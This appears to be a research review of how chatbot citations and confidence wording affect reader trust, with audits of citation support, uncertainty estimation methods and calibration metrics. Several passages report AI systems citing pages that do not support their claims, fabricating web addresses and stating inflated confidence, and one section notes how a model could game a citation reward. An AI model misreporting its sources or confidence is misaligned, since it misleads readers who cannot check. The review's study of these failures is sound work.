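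Explanations that contradicted themselves did help participants reject wrong answers. One response said that more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is about half. Participants agreed with 69.7% of wrong answers whose explanations contradicted themselves, compared with 83.3% of those with consistent explanations. Only three of the twelve wrong explanations had such contradictions, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

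Readers are better at choosing which answer to trust when the interface shows them what the sources support. Łajewska and Balog (2026), in *Trust Me on This*, showed crowd workers pairs of answers, one based on relevant documents and the other on poor documents or on the model's memory alone. The workers chose the one they trusted more, then chose again after seeing a truthful note on each answer. The notes either listed the supporting passages, linked each statement to a passage, or identified which aspects of the question the answer had missed. The workers trusted the better answer more in 84 of 300 cases without notes and in 165 with them. Links from statements to passages moved the most choices from the worse answer to the better one (27 cases), followed by lists of passages (23) and notes on coverage (19).

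These differences between types are too small to rank them. There were only 21 workers, and six of them supplied 60% of the judgments. The notes also made the worse answer easier to identify, since it often came with a statement that it had no traceable origin. In their comments, some workers dismissed sources as irrelevant to matters of opinion, and others preferred the worse answer because it was clearer or more practical.

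The largest improvement comes from Law, Li and colleagues (2026), who built a chatbot that analyses records of website visits in *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots*. Its citations open a panel with the steps behind a figure, such as which visitors it counted and how many reached the checkout. In one experiment, 90 people rated ten statements, four of them wrong, from −3 (very inaccurate) to +3 (very accurate). One group saw only the statements, another also saw the program code behind them, and a third also saw the citation panels. Wrong statements scored 1.63 on average without support, 0.03 with code and −2.17 with citations. Correct statements averaged 1.11, 2.40 and 2.79 respectively.

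These citations lowered trust in errors, while invented links raised trust in Li and Aral's experiment, because participants had less checking to do. A reader of an AI Overview has to open a link, find the relevant passage and decide whether it supports the claim. Law and colleagues put the evidence next to the statement and marked both the wrong claim and the conflicting part of the analysis in red. The red marks probably account for much of the effect, but the experiment had no group that saw the panels without them. The scores for code suggest that evidence also helps without such marks, even when it is hard to read. The researchers had planted the errors themselves, so every mark was correct. A real checker would miss some errors and mark some correct claims in red.

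### Precision and recall

Most chatbots show links without such verdicts, so the value of a citation to someone who doesn't check it depends on how often the source supports the claim. Researchers use two measures of support:

- *Citation precision* is the share of citations that support the claim they accompany.
- *Citation recall* is the share of claims that their citations support, out of all the claims that need one.

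Suppose an answer about sotorasib makes five claims, covering its target, its year of approval, the cancer it treats, its dose and its most common side effect. The first four claims have one citation each and the side effect has none. The sources support the first three claims, but the page cited for the dose doesn't mention it. Three of the four citations support their claims, so citation precision is 75%. Three of the five claims have a supporting citation, so citation recall is 60%.

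Deleting the citation for the dose would raise precision to 100% and leave recall at 60%. The answer would make the same claims, but readers could see that two of them have no source. Deleting both unsupported claims would raise recall to 100% as well. A system can get perfect scores by writing very little, so an audit should also report how many claims each answer makes.

Precision bears more directly on trust because it is the chance that a citation the reader sees supports its claim. Recall measures how much of the answer the reader could verify. Neither measures whether the claims are true, since the uncited side effect may be correct and the page cited for the target may name the wrong mutation.

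Researchers also apply these terms differently. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), a paper on training research agents, prompts a language model to accept a citation if the cited text contains some key points of the statement. By that standard, a page about sotorasib might count as a good citation even if it gives a different dose from the statement.

### What audits find

AI answers cite relevant pages much more often than pages that support their claims. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had 14 models research 130 questions on the web and write reports with citations. A program paired each citation with the text it covered and fetched the cited page. A language model then judged whether the page was on the same topic and whether it supported the specific facts, numbers and dates. The researchers calibrated the judgments of support by reviewing 50 to 100 of them by hand.

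Across the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of links worked and 81% to 96% of pages were relevant. But the share of pages that supported the claims they were cited for ranged from 39% for GPT-5 Mini to 77% for Claude Opus 4.5. Readers who clicked a link and skimmed the page would usually see that it was about the right subject, and many would check no further.

Onweller and colleagues also varied how many tool calls, such as web searches, two of the models could make before writing.

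| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4: relevant | GPT-5.4: supporting | Claude Opus 4.6: relevant | Claude Opus 4.6: supporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100.0% | 78.6% | 100.0% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 99.0% | 45.9% | 92.3% | 74.4% |
| 50 | 96.5% | 38.0% | 98.0% | 61.2% |
| 150 | 99.2% | 16.7% | 100.0% | 57.9% |

The cited pages stayed on topic even as they supported the claims less often, so a reader's quick check would not have revealed the problem. The researchers suggest that the models confuse facts from different pages when they have to combine many sources. Longer research may also produce more specific claims, which are harder to support. Either way, an answer that draws on more research looks more trustworthy but can have worse citations.

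The absolute figures may make the citations look somewhat less reliable than they were. When a citation came at the end of a passage, the program applied it to every uncited sentence before it, although the citation may have been only for the last one. The judge also counted uncertain cases as unsupported. Newer models have since replaced the ones tested.

Results from other audits vary widely. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) cites an audit called DeepTRACE, which put citation accuracy at 40% to 80% across systems. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites another, with figures from 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search. These audits used different questions, systems and definitions of support, so their results can't be compared directly. The second paper also reports that 3% to 13% of cited web addresses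 were fabricated. An audit that scores only pages that open would leave out these citations and make a system look better than it is.

The automatic judges are another source of error. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) had people label 50 sentences from AI-written reports by whether they were adequately supported and, if not, what was wrong. Their automatic method gave the same label in 76% of cases. That is respectable for a task with six possible labels on which people also disagree, but it means a difference of a few points between two systems may come from the judge.

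*Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) examines whether claims made by chatbots that search the web are more accurate when web pages support them. At least 15% to 20% of the claims had no support in any page the chatbot had cited or retrieved, and these claims were less factual than the rest. Some other claims had support only in pages the chatbot had retrieved but not cited. For ChatGPT, claims supported by their own citations had the highest average factuality score, 3.47, compared with 3.33 for claims supported only by uncited pages.

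When a cited source supports a claim, that is some evidence that the claim is accurate. But readers who don't check the source see only whether the claim has a citation. If half of a system's citations don't support their claims, the presence of a citation is much weaker evidence of accuracy than a source that supports the claim.

### Citing only what a passage supports

Some of the failures come from losing track of where a claim came from. Research systems often divide the work among several language model agents. One searches, another writes notes on the results, and an "orchestrator" assembles the report. Hirsch and colleagues traced errors through three such open-source systems by comparing what each agent wrote with what it had received. An agent could add a claim that its material didn't support, rely on material that had no citation, drop a citation, or keep only some of the citations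 it needed.

In Nvidia's AI-Q system, 3.8% of passages copied from a single page had problems, compared with 62.0% of summaries of several pages. The orchestrator introduced 84.7% of the errors in the final reports. About 31% of the orchestrator's errors were unsupported claims and the rest were citation mistakes, so many of the faulty claims had support that the reader could no longer trace.

Hirsch and colleagues then tried two simple changes. They told the orchestrator not to use uncited information, and they gave it passages from the sources instead of another agent's notes. Citation recall rose by 5 percentage points and precision by 3 to 7 points. These gains are modest, but they required no retraining and did not lower the quality of the reports.

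A developer can go further and make every citation depend on a check:

1. Copy passages word for word from the retrieved pages, and give each an identifier tied to its page.
2. Have the model write each claim from one or more of these passages and record which ones it used.
3. Give a separate checker only the claim and those passages, and ask whether they support the whole claim, including any figures and dates.
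4. Attach the citation if the claim passes. If it fails, narrow the claim, look for another passage, delete the claim or leave it without a citation.

An imperfect check can still be useful. Suppose 60 of 100 draft citations support their claims, and the checker passes 90% of the good ones and 20% of the bad ones. It would keep 54 good citations and 8 bad ones, which raises precision from 60% to 87%. It would also drop 6 good citations, whose claims would then look unsupported. A stricter checker would raise precision further but drop more good citations. Onweller and colleagues cite related work that found a similar trade-off between coverage and correctness when comparing citations added during writing with citations added afterwards.

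The same check can also supply a score for reinforcement learning. Citation recall gives a claim honestly left uncited the same zero as one with a bad citation, so training on recall alone doesn't discourage a model from adding a doubtful citation that might count. A developer who wants unsupported claims to remain visibly uncited could instead give 1 point for a supporting citation, 0 for no citation and −2 for a citation that doesn't support its claim. If *p* is the chance that the source supports the claim, citing it earns *p* − 2(1 − *p*) points on average. This is above zero only when *p* is greater than two thirds, so the model does best by citing only above that threshold. The score would also have to reward useful answers, or the model could avoid every penalty by citing nothing.

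Whatever produces the score has to read the cited passages. Hou and colleagues' model judges barely responded when links led to the wrong pages, so a model trained on their scores would learn to write references that look right. A test of relevance is also too weak, because the models in Onweller and colleagues' audit already cited mostly relevant pages. None of the experiments above trained a model on a strict test of support and then measured whether readers judged its answers better.

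Readers also have to notice when a citation is missing. In the 2025 experiment by Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 29 participants wrote that they had rejected the chatbot's answer when it had no sources, and one called the absence of links a "red flag". Overall, though, participants accepted wrong answers more often without sources than with them. A missing citation is easy to overlook, especially when a single reference at the end of a paragraph seems to cover everything before it. Citing sentence by sentence would make the gaps easier to see. A short statement that the system found no source, like the notes in Łajewska and Balog's experiment, would be even clearer.

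### When the source is wrong

Comparing claims with cited passages doesn't show whether the passages are true. A chatbot might repeat the false claim that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy and cite the website promoting ginger where it found the claim. That citation would pass the check, and an answer made up of such claims would have perfect precision and recall. The citation might do more harm than a broken link, because a reader who opened it would find the claim confirmed.

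In Search Arena, voters were slightly more likely to choose answers that cited community platforms such as Substack or social media such as TikTok, and slightly less likely to choose those that cited Wikipedia. Miroyan and colleagues suggest that Wikipedia articles are often too broad for the question or too old for news, so the voters may have had good reasons for their choices. Still, a developer can't assume from these votes that people will avoid weak sources unprompted.

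Developers can limit searches to sources they have vetted, which works best in fields such as medicine that have recognised authorities. They can also require support from two independent sources, but many web pages copy one another, and repeated copies of an error add no evidence. Both methods still leave some false claims with supporting citations. To catch those, developers need to estimate whether the claim itself is true, using evidence beyond the page the chatbot cites.

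## Estimating how reliable each answer or claim is

A system can match its wording, detail and citations to an answer's reliability only if it can estimate that reliability before anyone has checked the answer. Researchers develop methods for doing this on questions with known answers, then rely on them for questions whose answers are unknown.

### Choosing and grading the unit

One reliability estimate is enough for a one-line answer. But if a paragraph on sotorasib gets the year right and the mutation wrong, a single score will be too low for the first claim and too high for the second. Scoring each sentence only partly solves this, because one sentence may contain both claims. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) compared methods that split an answer into sentences or claims, score each one and combine the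 scores. Scoring claims generally worked better than scoring sentences.

A language model usually splits the answer, following a prompt that asks for the smallest separate facts, but it doesn't always find them. *IUQ* (2026) gives the example of "Nobuhiro was born in 1976, in Osaka, Japan", which a model might return as one claim although the year could be right and the city wrong. The IUQ method therefore generates several questions about each claim, so one can test the year and another the city. According to *MUCH* (2025), a benchmark of claims in four languages, all known claim-level methods split answers with a prompted model or by hand, so two runs may divide the same answer differently.

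To test reliability estimates, researchers grade each claim as right or wrong against outside knowledge, as *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) does, and compare the grades with the estimates. The grading rule affects the result. If the reference answer is "$0.10", an exact-match rule rejects "10 cents", while a rule that compares meanings accepts it. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, points out that papers use different rules but compare their results as if they had used the same one.

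A developer who needs one score for the whole answer can average the claim scores, but an average can hide a serious error. For example, nine claims at 0.95 and one at 0.20 average 0.875. Removing the low-scoring claims avoids this problem, and Bouchard and colleagues found it highly effective at making long answers more accurate. To hedge only the doubtful claims, a developer has to keep the separate scores.

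### Signals from a single answer

The signal that takes the least extra computation is the probability the model gave each token (a word or part of a word) as it wrote. The model computes these probabilities anyway, although not every provider reveals them. Multiplying them together would penalise long answers, so a common method takes their geometric mean. For three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, this is about 0.62. The two high probabilities partly hide the low one, which might belong to the letter that distinguishes the mutation G12C from G12D. Token probabilities also reflect uncertainty about wording. A model may give nearly all its probability to one amount but split it between "10 cents" and "$0.10".

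A system can ask the model whether its own answer is true, as Steyvers and colleagues did for trivia. This takes one short extra request and still requires access to the model's probabilities.

Asking a model for a percentage requires only its text output. *Probability is Not Enough* (2026) describes three versions of this method. The model can give one number with its answer, list two candidate answers with a probability for each, or divide 100% among several candidates, including "None of the above". A single number may be based only on the model's top answer, whereas dividing 100% forces the model to account for other answers.

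The confidence percentages that models state are often too high. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), a model trained to forecast events was right 70% of the time when it stated 93% confidence, and 44% of the time when it stated 75%.

### Signals from several answers

*Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (Liu and Cohan, 2026) defines confidence in a sentence as 1 minus the share of sampled answers that contradict it. Suppose a chatbot writes that sotorasib targets KRAS G12C, and the developer asks it the same question ten more times. Six of the new answers name G12C, three name G12D and one doesn't mention the mutation. Three of the ten contradict the original sentence, so its confidence is 0.7. If the original answer had named G12D, six would contradict it and its confidence would be 0.4.

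This rule treats the silent sample as if it supported the sentence. *MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025) counts silence as half a contradiction, which gives 0.65 for G12C. Counting only the samples that support the claim gives 0.6. The choice of rule matters much more for details that most samples leave out. If the original answer includes an invented trial result that none of the ten samples mentions, that result gets a confidence of 1.0 under the first rule, 0.5 under the second and 0 under the third. Bouchard and colleagues found that measuring support for each claim in this way worked at least as well as more complex methods.

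Ten samples give only a rough estimate. If 30% of all possible answers would contradict the sentence, the share in a set of ten will typically be off by about 14 percentage points. Twenty samples reduce that error to about 10 points but take twice as much computation to generate. Checking 30 claims against 20 samples also takes 600 comparisons.

*Semantic entropy* measures how widely sampled answers to a question spread across different meanings. A program puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other, then calculates −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, where *p* is the share of answers in each group. If seven of ten answers give the mutation as G12C and three give G12D, the entropy is 0.88 bits. If the other three each give a different mutation, it rises to 1.36 bits, and if all ten agree, it is zero. For a long answer, the method turns each claim into a question and samples short answers to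 it.

Entropy measures uncertainty about the question, so it is the same whether the chatbot shows the reader G12C or G12D. A system that uses it should therefore show an answer from the largest group. To convert entropy into a probability that the answer is right, the developer has to measure how often answers at each level of entropy are right.

### Activations and outside evidence

A *probe* is a small classifier that reads a model's activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes text. Researchers train it on graded answers. Running it on each new answer adds almost no computation, but the method requires access to the model's internals and enough graded examples. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, a probe and the model's stated percentages separated right from wrong forecasts about equally well (both had an AUC of about 0.76). The probe was better calibrated,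 with an expected calibration error of 0.044 compared with 0.093 for the stated percentages.

*Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that, in the models it examines, the pattern of activations that tracks accuracy is almost unrelated to the one that tracks stated confidence. A model may therefore have useful information about its accuracy that it doesn't use when it states its confidence as a percentage.

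Developers without access to a chatbot's internals can have a second, open model read the answer and probe that model. *Grounding Probes* (2026) uses this approach to judge whether an answer agrees with a text the chatbot was given. Each probe works with only one reading model, but preparing a new probe takes less than an hour on a high-end chip.

All these signals come from models, so they can miss an error that the models share. Checking claims against retrieved text adds outside evidence. The system searches for pages about each claim, including pages that might contradict it, and a checker judges whether the retrieved passages support the claim. This requires a search and at least one judgment per claim. If the search finds nothing, the claim may still be true but obscure. As with citations, the retrieved page can also be wrong. The comparisons below don't include this method, so they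 can't show whether its accuracy justifies the extra searches and judgments.

### How the signals compare

*Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) reviews published results on factual questions and finds that AUC usually falls between 0.70 and 0.85. It also simulates a model that is wrong 25% of the time and withholds its least confident answers until only 5% of the rest are wrong. At an AUC of 0.71, the model would have to withhold 52% of its correct answers, and at 0.85 about 28%. Hedging doubtful answers instead of withholding them would keep the correct ones available, but at these AUC levels many correct answers would be hedged and some wrong ones would not.

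*Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (Yeh, Dong and colleagues, 2026) compared three confidence signals on five open models by using them to rewrite answers. The system estimates confidence, corrects the estimate using graded answers, looks up hedges that express about that much confidence, and has a model add them to the answer. The three signals were token probabilities, a panel of language models' ratings of how confident the original wording sounded, and "semantic uncertainty", the share of 20 sampled answers in the largest group.

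When the correction and the test used the same set of questions, semantic uncertainty worked best. It reduced calibration error in the wording by 45% to 59%, compared with 42% to 51% for token probabilities and 38% to 43% for the original wording. On new question sets, semantic uncertainty and token probabilities each came first in six of twelve comparisons, which doesn't clearly support Yeh and colleagues' claim that semantic uncertainty is the strongest signal there too. The researchers averaged token probabilities over the answers in the largest group, which required the same 20 samples, so the results don't show that token probabilities can replace semantic uncertainty with less computation.

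Reading activations may add little once a developer has generated samples. Liang and colleagues trained classifiers on features from 20 samples, then added token probabilities and activations. On trivia, AUC rose from 0.87 with the samples alone to 0.91 with all three for one Qwen model, and from 0.88 to 0.90 for a Llama model. Developers therefore choose largely between generating samples for every answer and collecting graded training examples in advance.

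These averages hide a large difference between kinds of error. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) sampled 15 extra answers per question and separated errors that the model repeated every time from errors that varied. The table averages their AUC figures over four models and two question sets.

| Signal | Errors that vary | Errors repeated every time |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.75 | 0.56 |
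| Asking whether the answer is true | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Probe, same question set | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| Probe, new question set | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| Probes on two models, new question set | 0.92 | 0.83 |

Semantic entropy was among the best signals for errors that varied between samples, but it was worse than guessing when the model repeated the same error. It measures how much the meaning of sampled answers varies, so it can't distinguish a repeated error from a well-known fact. The probes also lost accuracy on repeated errors but remained useful, especially with a second model.

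### New subjects and reasoning models

In Tan and colleagues' experiment, moving a probe between trivia and science questions lowered its AUC by only a few points, but other changes can lower it much more. *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (2026) trained a probe on prepared pairs of answers, on which it reached an AUC of 0.943. When the researchers applied the probe's learned direction to text the model wrote itself, AUC fell to 0.477, no better than chance. A developer should therefore train and test a probe on the model's own answers to the kinds of questions its users ask.

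Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, change which signals of reliability are useful. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (Del, Kängsepp and colleagues, 2026) tested three of these models on exam questions and mathematics problems. It compared the confidence the models stated as a percentage, the share of samples that agreed with the most common answer, and a simple average of the two. The table gives the AUC for each.

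| Signal | Samples | Mathematics | Science and engineering | Humanities and other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated percentage | 1 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| Stated percentage | 8 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.73 |
| Agreement | 2 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Agreement | 8 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| Both | 2 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Both | 8 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.77 |

Combining both signals with two samples worked better than using either signal alone with eight. This takes much less computation, because every sample from a reasoning model includes another long chain of reasoning. Performance still varied by subject. In law, a single stated percentage had an AUC of only 0.57, and combining both signals over eight samples raised it to 0.68.

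Agreement between repeated answers may be a weaker signal in reasoning models because their errors vary less. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, switched reasoning on and off in two Qwen3 models, so that training could not explain the difference. In all ten comparisons, reasoning made two wrong answers to the same question more likely to match. On one set of mathematics problems, the chance of a match rose from 38% to 51% for the smaller model. Reasoning also made the models wrong less often. In the smaller model, a higher probability for the final answer predicted that it was right when reasoning was off, but wrong when reasoning was on. A developer who adds reasoning to a chatbot therefore has to retest its confidence signals.

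### Matching the model or matching the facts

Suppose a model is sampled ten times and says every time that lightning never strikes the same place twice, a popular misconception. No sample contradicts the claim, so the model's confidence is 1.0 and its semantic entropy is zero. Under faithful calibration, the model should state the claim firmly, but not under factual calibration, because the claim is false.

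Yona and colleagues, who favour the faithful target, accept this result. They think "I am confident" should mean that the model would probably give the same answer if asked again, and here it would. They call such errors "honest mistakes" and would correct them by giving the model better knowledge. They argue that a model can learn to report its own uncertainty, but may never be able to tell all its errors from its correct answers. They also object that factual calibration alone can be useless, because a model can achieve it by giving every answer the same confidence, equal to its average accuracy.

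Supporters of factual calibration can reply that the reader asked about lightning, not about whether the chatbot would repeat itself. They can avoid the problem of uniform confidence by also requiring discrimination, and they can use graded answers to correct the estimate. If the model's unanimous answers are right 85% of the time, it should express 85% confidence in this one. That is better than certainty, but every unanimous answer gets the same correction, so it doesn't identify the misconception.

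Identifying an error that a model repeats takes a signal other than agreement among its answers. Tan and colleagues' probes could detect many repeated errors, and a second model helped because models often repeat different errors. A larger Llama model repeated the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which one Qwen model had repeated an error. Popular misconceptions are probably harder to catch with a second model than that average suggests, because both models may have learned them from similar text. Retrieved text is more promising for these, since many pages correct well-known misconceptions.

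The two targets can conflict in practice. Liu and colleagues found only weak to moderate correlations between them for most models. They also tested three methods designed for factual calibration. Two of these sharply reduced faithfulness, in one case from 0.57 to 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 1. The third, which adjusts the model's probabilities with a single number, left faithfulness unchanged or improved it in 11 of 16 cases, so factual calibration doesn't always come at the expense of faithfulness. (Yeh and colleagues use "faithfulness" differently, for how little a reader's belief would have to change on learning the truth. In the terms used here, that is closer to factual calibration.)

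The faithful target also depends on what counts as the model's internal confidence. In *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026) estimated it in three ways from the same chains of reasoning. One model answered 11% of a set of expert questions correctly, but its average confidence was 0.82 by a method that uses activations, 0.61 by token probabilities and 0.70 by sampling. The scales aren't strictly comparable, but a developer still has to choose which estimate the wording should follow. If a probe detects doubt while all ten samples agree, a supporter of faithful calibration could reasonably count the probe's reading as the model's confidence, and both camps would then want a hedge.

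For readers who can't check an answer, the factual target is better because they need to know whether they can act on the claim. Matching the wording to agreement between samples is still a useful first step, since it would flag many errors that vary from sample to sample. But Tan and colleagues found that those errors become much rarer as models get larger, while repeated errors stay about as common or increase slightly. If that trend continues, agreement between samples will miss a growing share of the remaining errors.

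## Scoring how closely presentation follows reliability

An estimate of reliability helps readers only if the answer's presentation conveys it. To test whether it does, researchers ask readers how likely each answer is to be correct, grade the answers, and measure how well the readers' confidence matches the grades. They need more than one score, because good calibration doesn't guarantee good discrimination.

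### Three scores

In the formulas below, *N* is the number of answers, *r* is a reader's confidence in an answer, and *y* is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong.

With *n* as the number of answers in a band of similar confidence, the expected calibration error is

ECE = Σ (*n* / *N*) × |average *r* − average *y*|

A score of zero is perfect. As Steyvers and colleagues point out, the score leaves out the direction of each gap, so it doesn't show whether readers trust the answers too much or too little. Even a perfectly calibrated reader rarely scores zero. If ten answers each have a 60% chance of being correct and the reader gives each a confidence of 0.6, chance alone produces an average ECE of 0.12. With 1,000 answers spread evenly over ten bands, the figure is still about 0.03.

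To calculate AUC, researchers pair every correct answer with every wrong one:

AUC = (pairs in which the correct answer has higher confidence + ½ × tied pairs) / all pairs

Ties in confidence are common because people give round numbers. The formula that Steyvers and colleagues print counts ties as zero, so a reader who gave every answer the same confidence would score 0. Counting ties as half gives that reader 0.5, the score for guessing. Readers also differ in how much they trust chatbots, so a confidence of 0.7 from one reader may mean the same as 0.9 from another. It is therefore better to calculate AUC for each reader and average the results, as Steyvers and colleagues did.

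The Brier score is the average squared difference between confidence and correctness:

Brier = (1 / *N*) × Σ (*r* − *y*)²

Lower is better, and a reader who always answers 0.5 scores 0.25. The score rewards honesty. Suppose an answer has a probability *q* of being correct and a forecaster reports *r*. The penalty is (1 − *r*)² if the answer is correct and *r*² if it is wrong, so the expected penalty is

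*q*(1 − *r*)² + (1 − *q*)*r*² = (*r* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

The forecaster can't change the last term, and the term before it is zero only when *r* equals *q*, so the best strategy is to report the true probability. This would not hold without the squares. If the penalty were the absolute difference between *r* and *y*, a forecaster who thought an answer 70% likely to be correct would expect a penalty of 0.42 for reporting 0.7 and only 0.30 for claiming certainty.

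### Ten answers in three presentations

Suppose a chatbot gives ten answers, of which six are correct, and readers can't check any of them. The table compares three ways of presenting the same ten answers.

| Presentation | Readers' confidence | ECE | AUC | Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) All sound assured | 0.85 for all ten | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.3025 |
| (b) All have the same hedge | 0.6 for all ten | 0 | 0.5 | 0.24 |
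| (c) Five sound assured (four correct), five have a hedge (two correct) | 0.9 for assured, 0.5 for hedged | 0.10 | 0.71 | 0.21 |

In (c), 80% of the assured answers and 40% of the hedged ones are correct, so readers are 10 points too confident in both groups and ECE is 0.10. Six correct and four wrong answers make 24 pairs. The correct answer has higher confidence in 12 pairs, the two are tied in 10, and the wrong answer has higher confidence in 2. Counting each tie as half, AUC is 17/24, or 0.71. For the Brier score, the four correct assured answers have penalties of 0.01 each, the wrong assured answer has 0.81, and the five hedged answers have 0.25 each. The total is 2.10, or 0.21 per answer.

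A developer who looked only at ECE would choose (b), which is perfectly calibrated, but its identical hedges give readers no way to tell which four answers are wrong. Suppose a reader acts only on answers that seem at least 70% likely to be correct. This reader would act on all ten answers in (a), including the four wrong ones, and on none in (b), even though six are correct. In (c), the reader would act on five answers, four of which are correct.

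The Brier score ranks (c) first because it combines calibration and discrimination. When everyone in a band gives the same confidence, it splits exactly into three parts:

Brier = calibration penalty − information + *p*(1 − *p*)

Here *p* is the share of all answers that are correct, so the last part is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 in every row. The calibration penalty is the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy, which is 0.0625 in (a), zero in (b) and 0.01 in (c). The information part measures how far accuracy within each band differs from overall accuracy, and is 0.04 in (c) and zero in the others. If readers in (c) learned to trust the chatbot 10 points less across the board, their Brier score would fall to 0.20. A general warning like this could not improve the score in (b), because the calibration penalty there is already zero.

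The last part also means that Brier scores from different question sets aren't directly comparable. If a chatbot is right nine times in ten, a reader who gives every answer a 0.9 probability of being correct gets a Brier score of 0.09, even if they can't tell the right answers from the wrong ones. An evaluation should therefore report the share of correct answers, ECE and AUC alongside the Brier score.

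### Comparing weight and validity for each cue

These scores measure how well readers judge the answers, but not which surface cues mislead them. Brunswik's lens model suggests a way to identify those cues. The procedure below, for human readers of chatbot answers, is a proposal rather than an established method.

1. Collect answers that the chatbot wrote in its ordinary way to the kinds of questions its users ask, and grade them.
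2. Record each answer's length, number of citations, number of exact figures, layout and hedges.
3. Show the answers to readers who can't check them, and ask how likely each is to be correct.
4. Regress correctness on the recorded features. Each coefficient estimates a cue's validity.
5. Regress reader confidence on the same features. Each coefficient estimates a cue's weight.

With features *x*₁ to *x*₅, the two regressions are

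*y* = *a* + *b*₁*x*₁ + … + *b*₅*x*₅ + error

*r* = *c* + *w*₁*x*₁ + … + *w*₅*x*₅ + error

Using linear regression for both validity (*b*) and weight (*w*) puts them on the same scale, in percentage points. If each additional standard deviation of length goes with 1 point more accuracy but 6 points more confidence, readers overtrust longer answers by 5 points per standard deviation. If hedged answers are 20 points less accurate than unhedged ones but readers trust them only 8 points less, readers underuse hedging as a warning. Regressing *r* − *y*, each reader's overconfidence in each answer, on the features gives *w* − *b* directly as coefficients, along with their margins of error.

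Matching every weight to its validity does not guarantee calibration. In (c) above, assured answers are 40 points more accurate than hedged ones, and readers trust them 40 points more. The hedge has the right weight, but readers are still 10 points too confident in both kinds of answer. That overconfidence would appear in the constant of the *r* − *y* regression. In (a) and (b), the regression can't estimate the validity of hedges, because either every answer has one or none does.

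The validity estimates have to come from the chatbot's ordinary answers, because randomly assigned cues don't predict correctness. Randomised experiments are better for estimating the weights, because the regression weights for length or citations could include trust that readers placed in the reasoning. A careful study would estimate the weights with both methods and investigate any large difference.

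The procedure also needs many answers. With 1,000 answers, 60% of them correct, the standard error of a validity estimate is about 1.5 percentage points per standard deviation of the cue. The standard error doubles if the other cues account for three quarters of that cue's variation, which could happen if longer answers usually have more citations and figures.

For rare cues, a simpler measure may be more useful. *Explain To Decide* (2023), a review of research on AI-assisted decisions, describes a pairwise definition of cue validity. To apply it to citations, a developer would take pairs of one correct and one wrong answer in which only one has a citation, and count how often the answer with the citation is correct. A cue that was right in its only comparison would have a validity of 100%, the same as a cue that was right in all 150 of its comparisons. A Bayesian version gives the first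 cue 67% and the second 99%, so a developer is less likely to rely on a cue because of one lucky case.

*Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) cites research by Brehmer and colleagues in which linear models fit people's judgments well, and more complex combinations of cues usually explained little of the remaining variation. The same research found that even experienced people differ substantially in the weights they give different cues, so weights are worth estimating for individual readers where there are enough ratings.

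### Comparing the wording with the model's confidence

Scoring faithful calibration requires a different comparison, between an answer's wording and the model's own confidence. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, introduced the most widely used score for this. They define the *decisiveness* of a claim as the probability that someone would give it judging only by the response. They measure model confidence by how rarely 20 further samples contradict the claim. A response's faithfulness is then

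1 − average |decisiveness − confidence|

where the average runs over all the claims in the response. Their example is a response stating that Barack Obama is an American politician and adding, "I think he was born in 1961, but I'm not sure." Suppose the first claim has a decisiveness and confidence of 1, while the second has a decisiveness of 0.5 and a confidence of 0.7. The gaps are 0 and 0.2, so faithfulness is 0.9.

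Averaging faithfulness over many responses would inflate the scores of confident models. A model that never hedges would get a score equal to its average confidence, so it could get 0.95 just by answering easy questions. The *conditional mean faithful generation* score (cMFG) corrects for this by sorting answers into ten bands of model confidence, averaging faithfulness within each band, and weighting the bands equally. A model that never hedges then has an average gap of about 0.5, so its cMFG is also about 0.5, which is the usual baseline. A perfect score is 1.

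Yona and colleagues tested five models, all now superseded, on two sets of factual questions. With ordinary instructions, the models never hedged and had cMFG scores of 0.52 to 0.57. Asking them to hedge when uncertain helped some models, but the best score was 0.70. The models often hedged when they were confident and answered firmly when they weren't. Liu and colleagues later found that such prompts could raise cMFG by up to 0.2, although no wording worked best for every model. In their 2026 review, Yona and colleagues still put leading models at 0.5 to 0.7.

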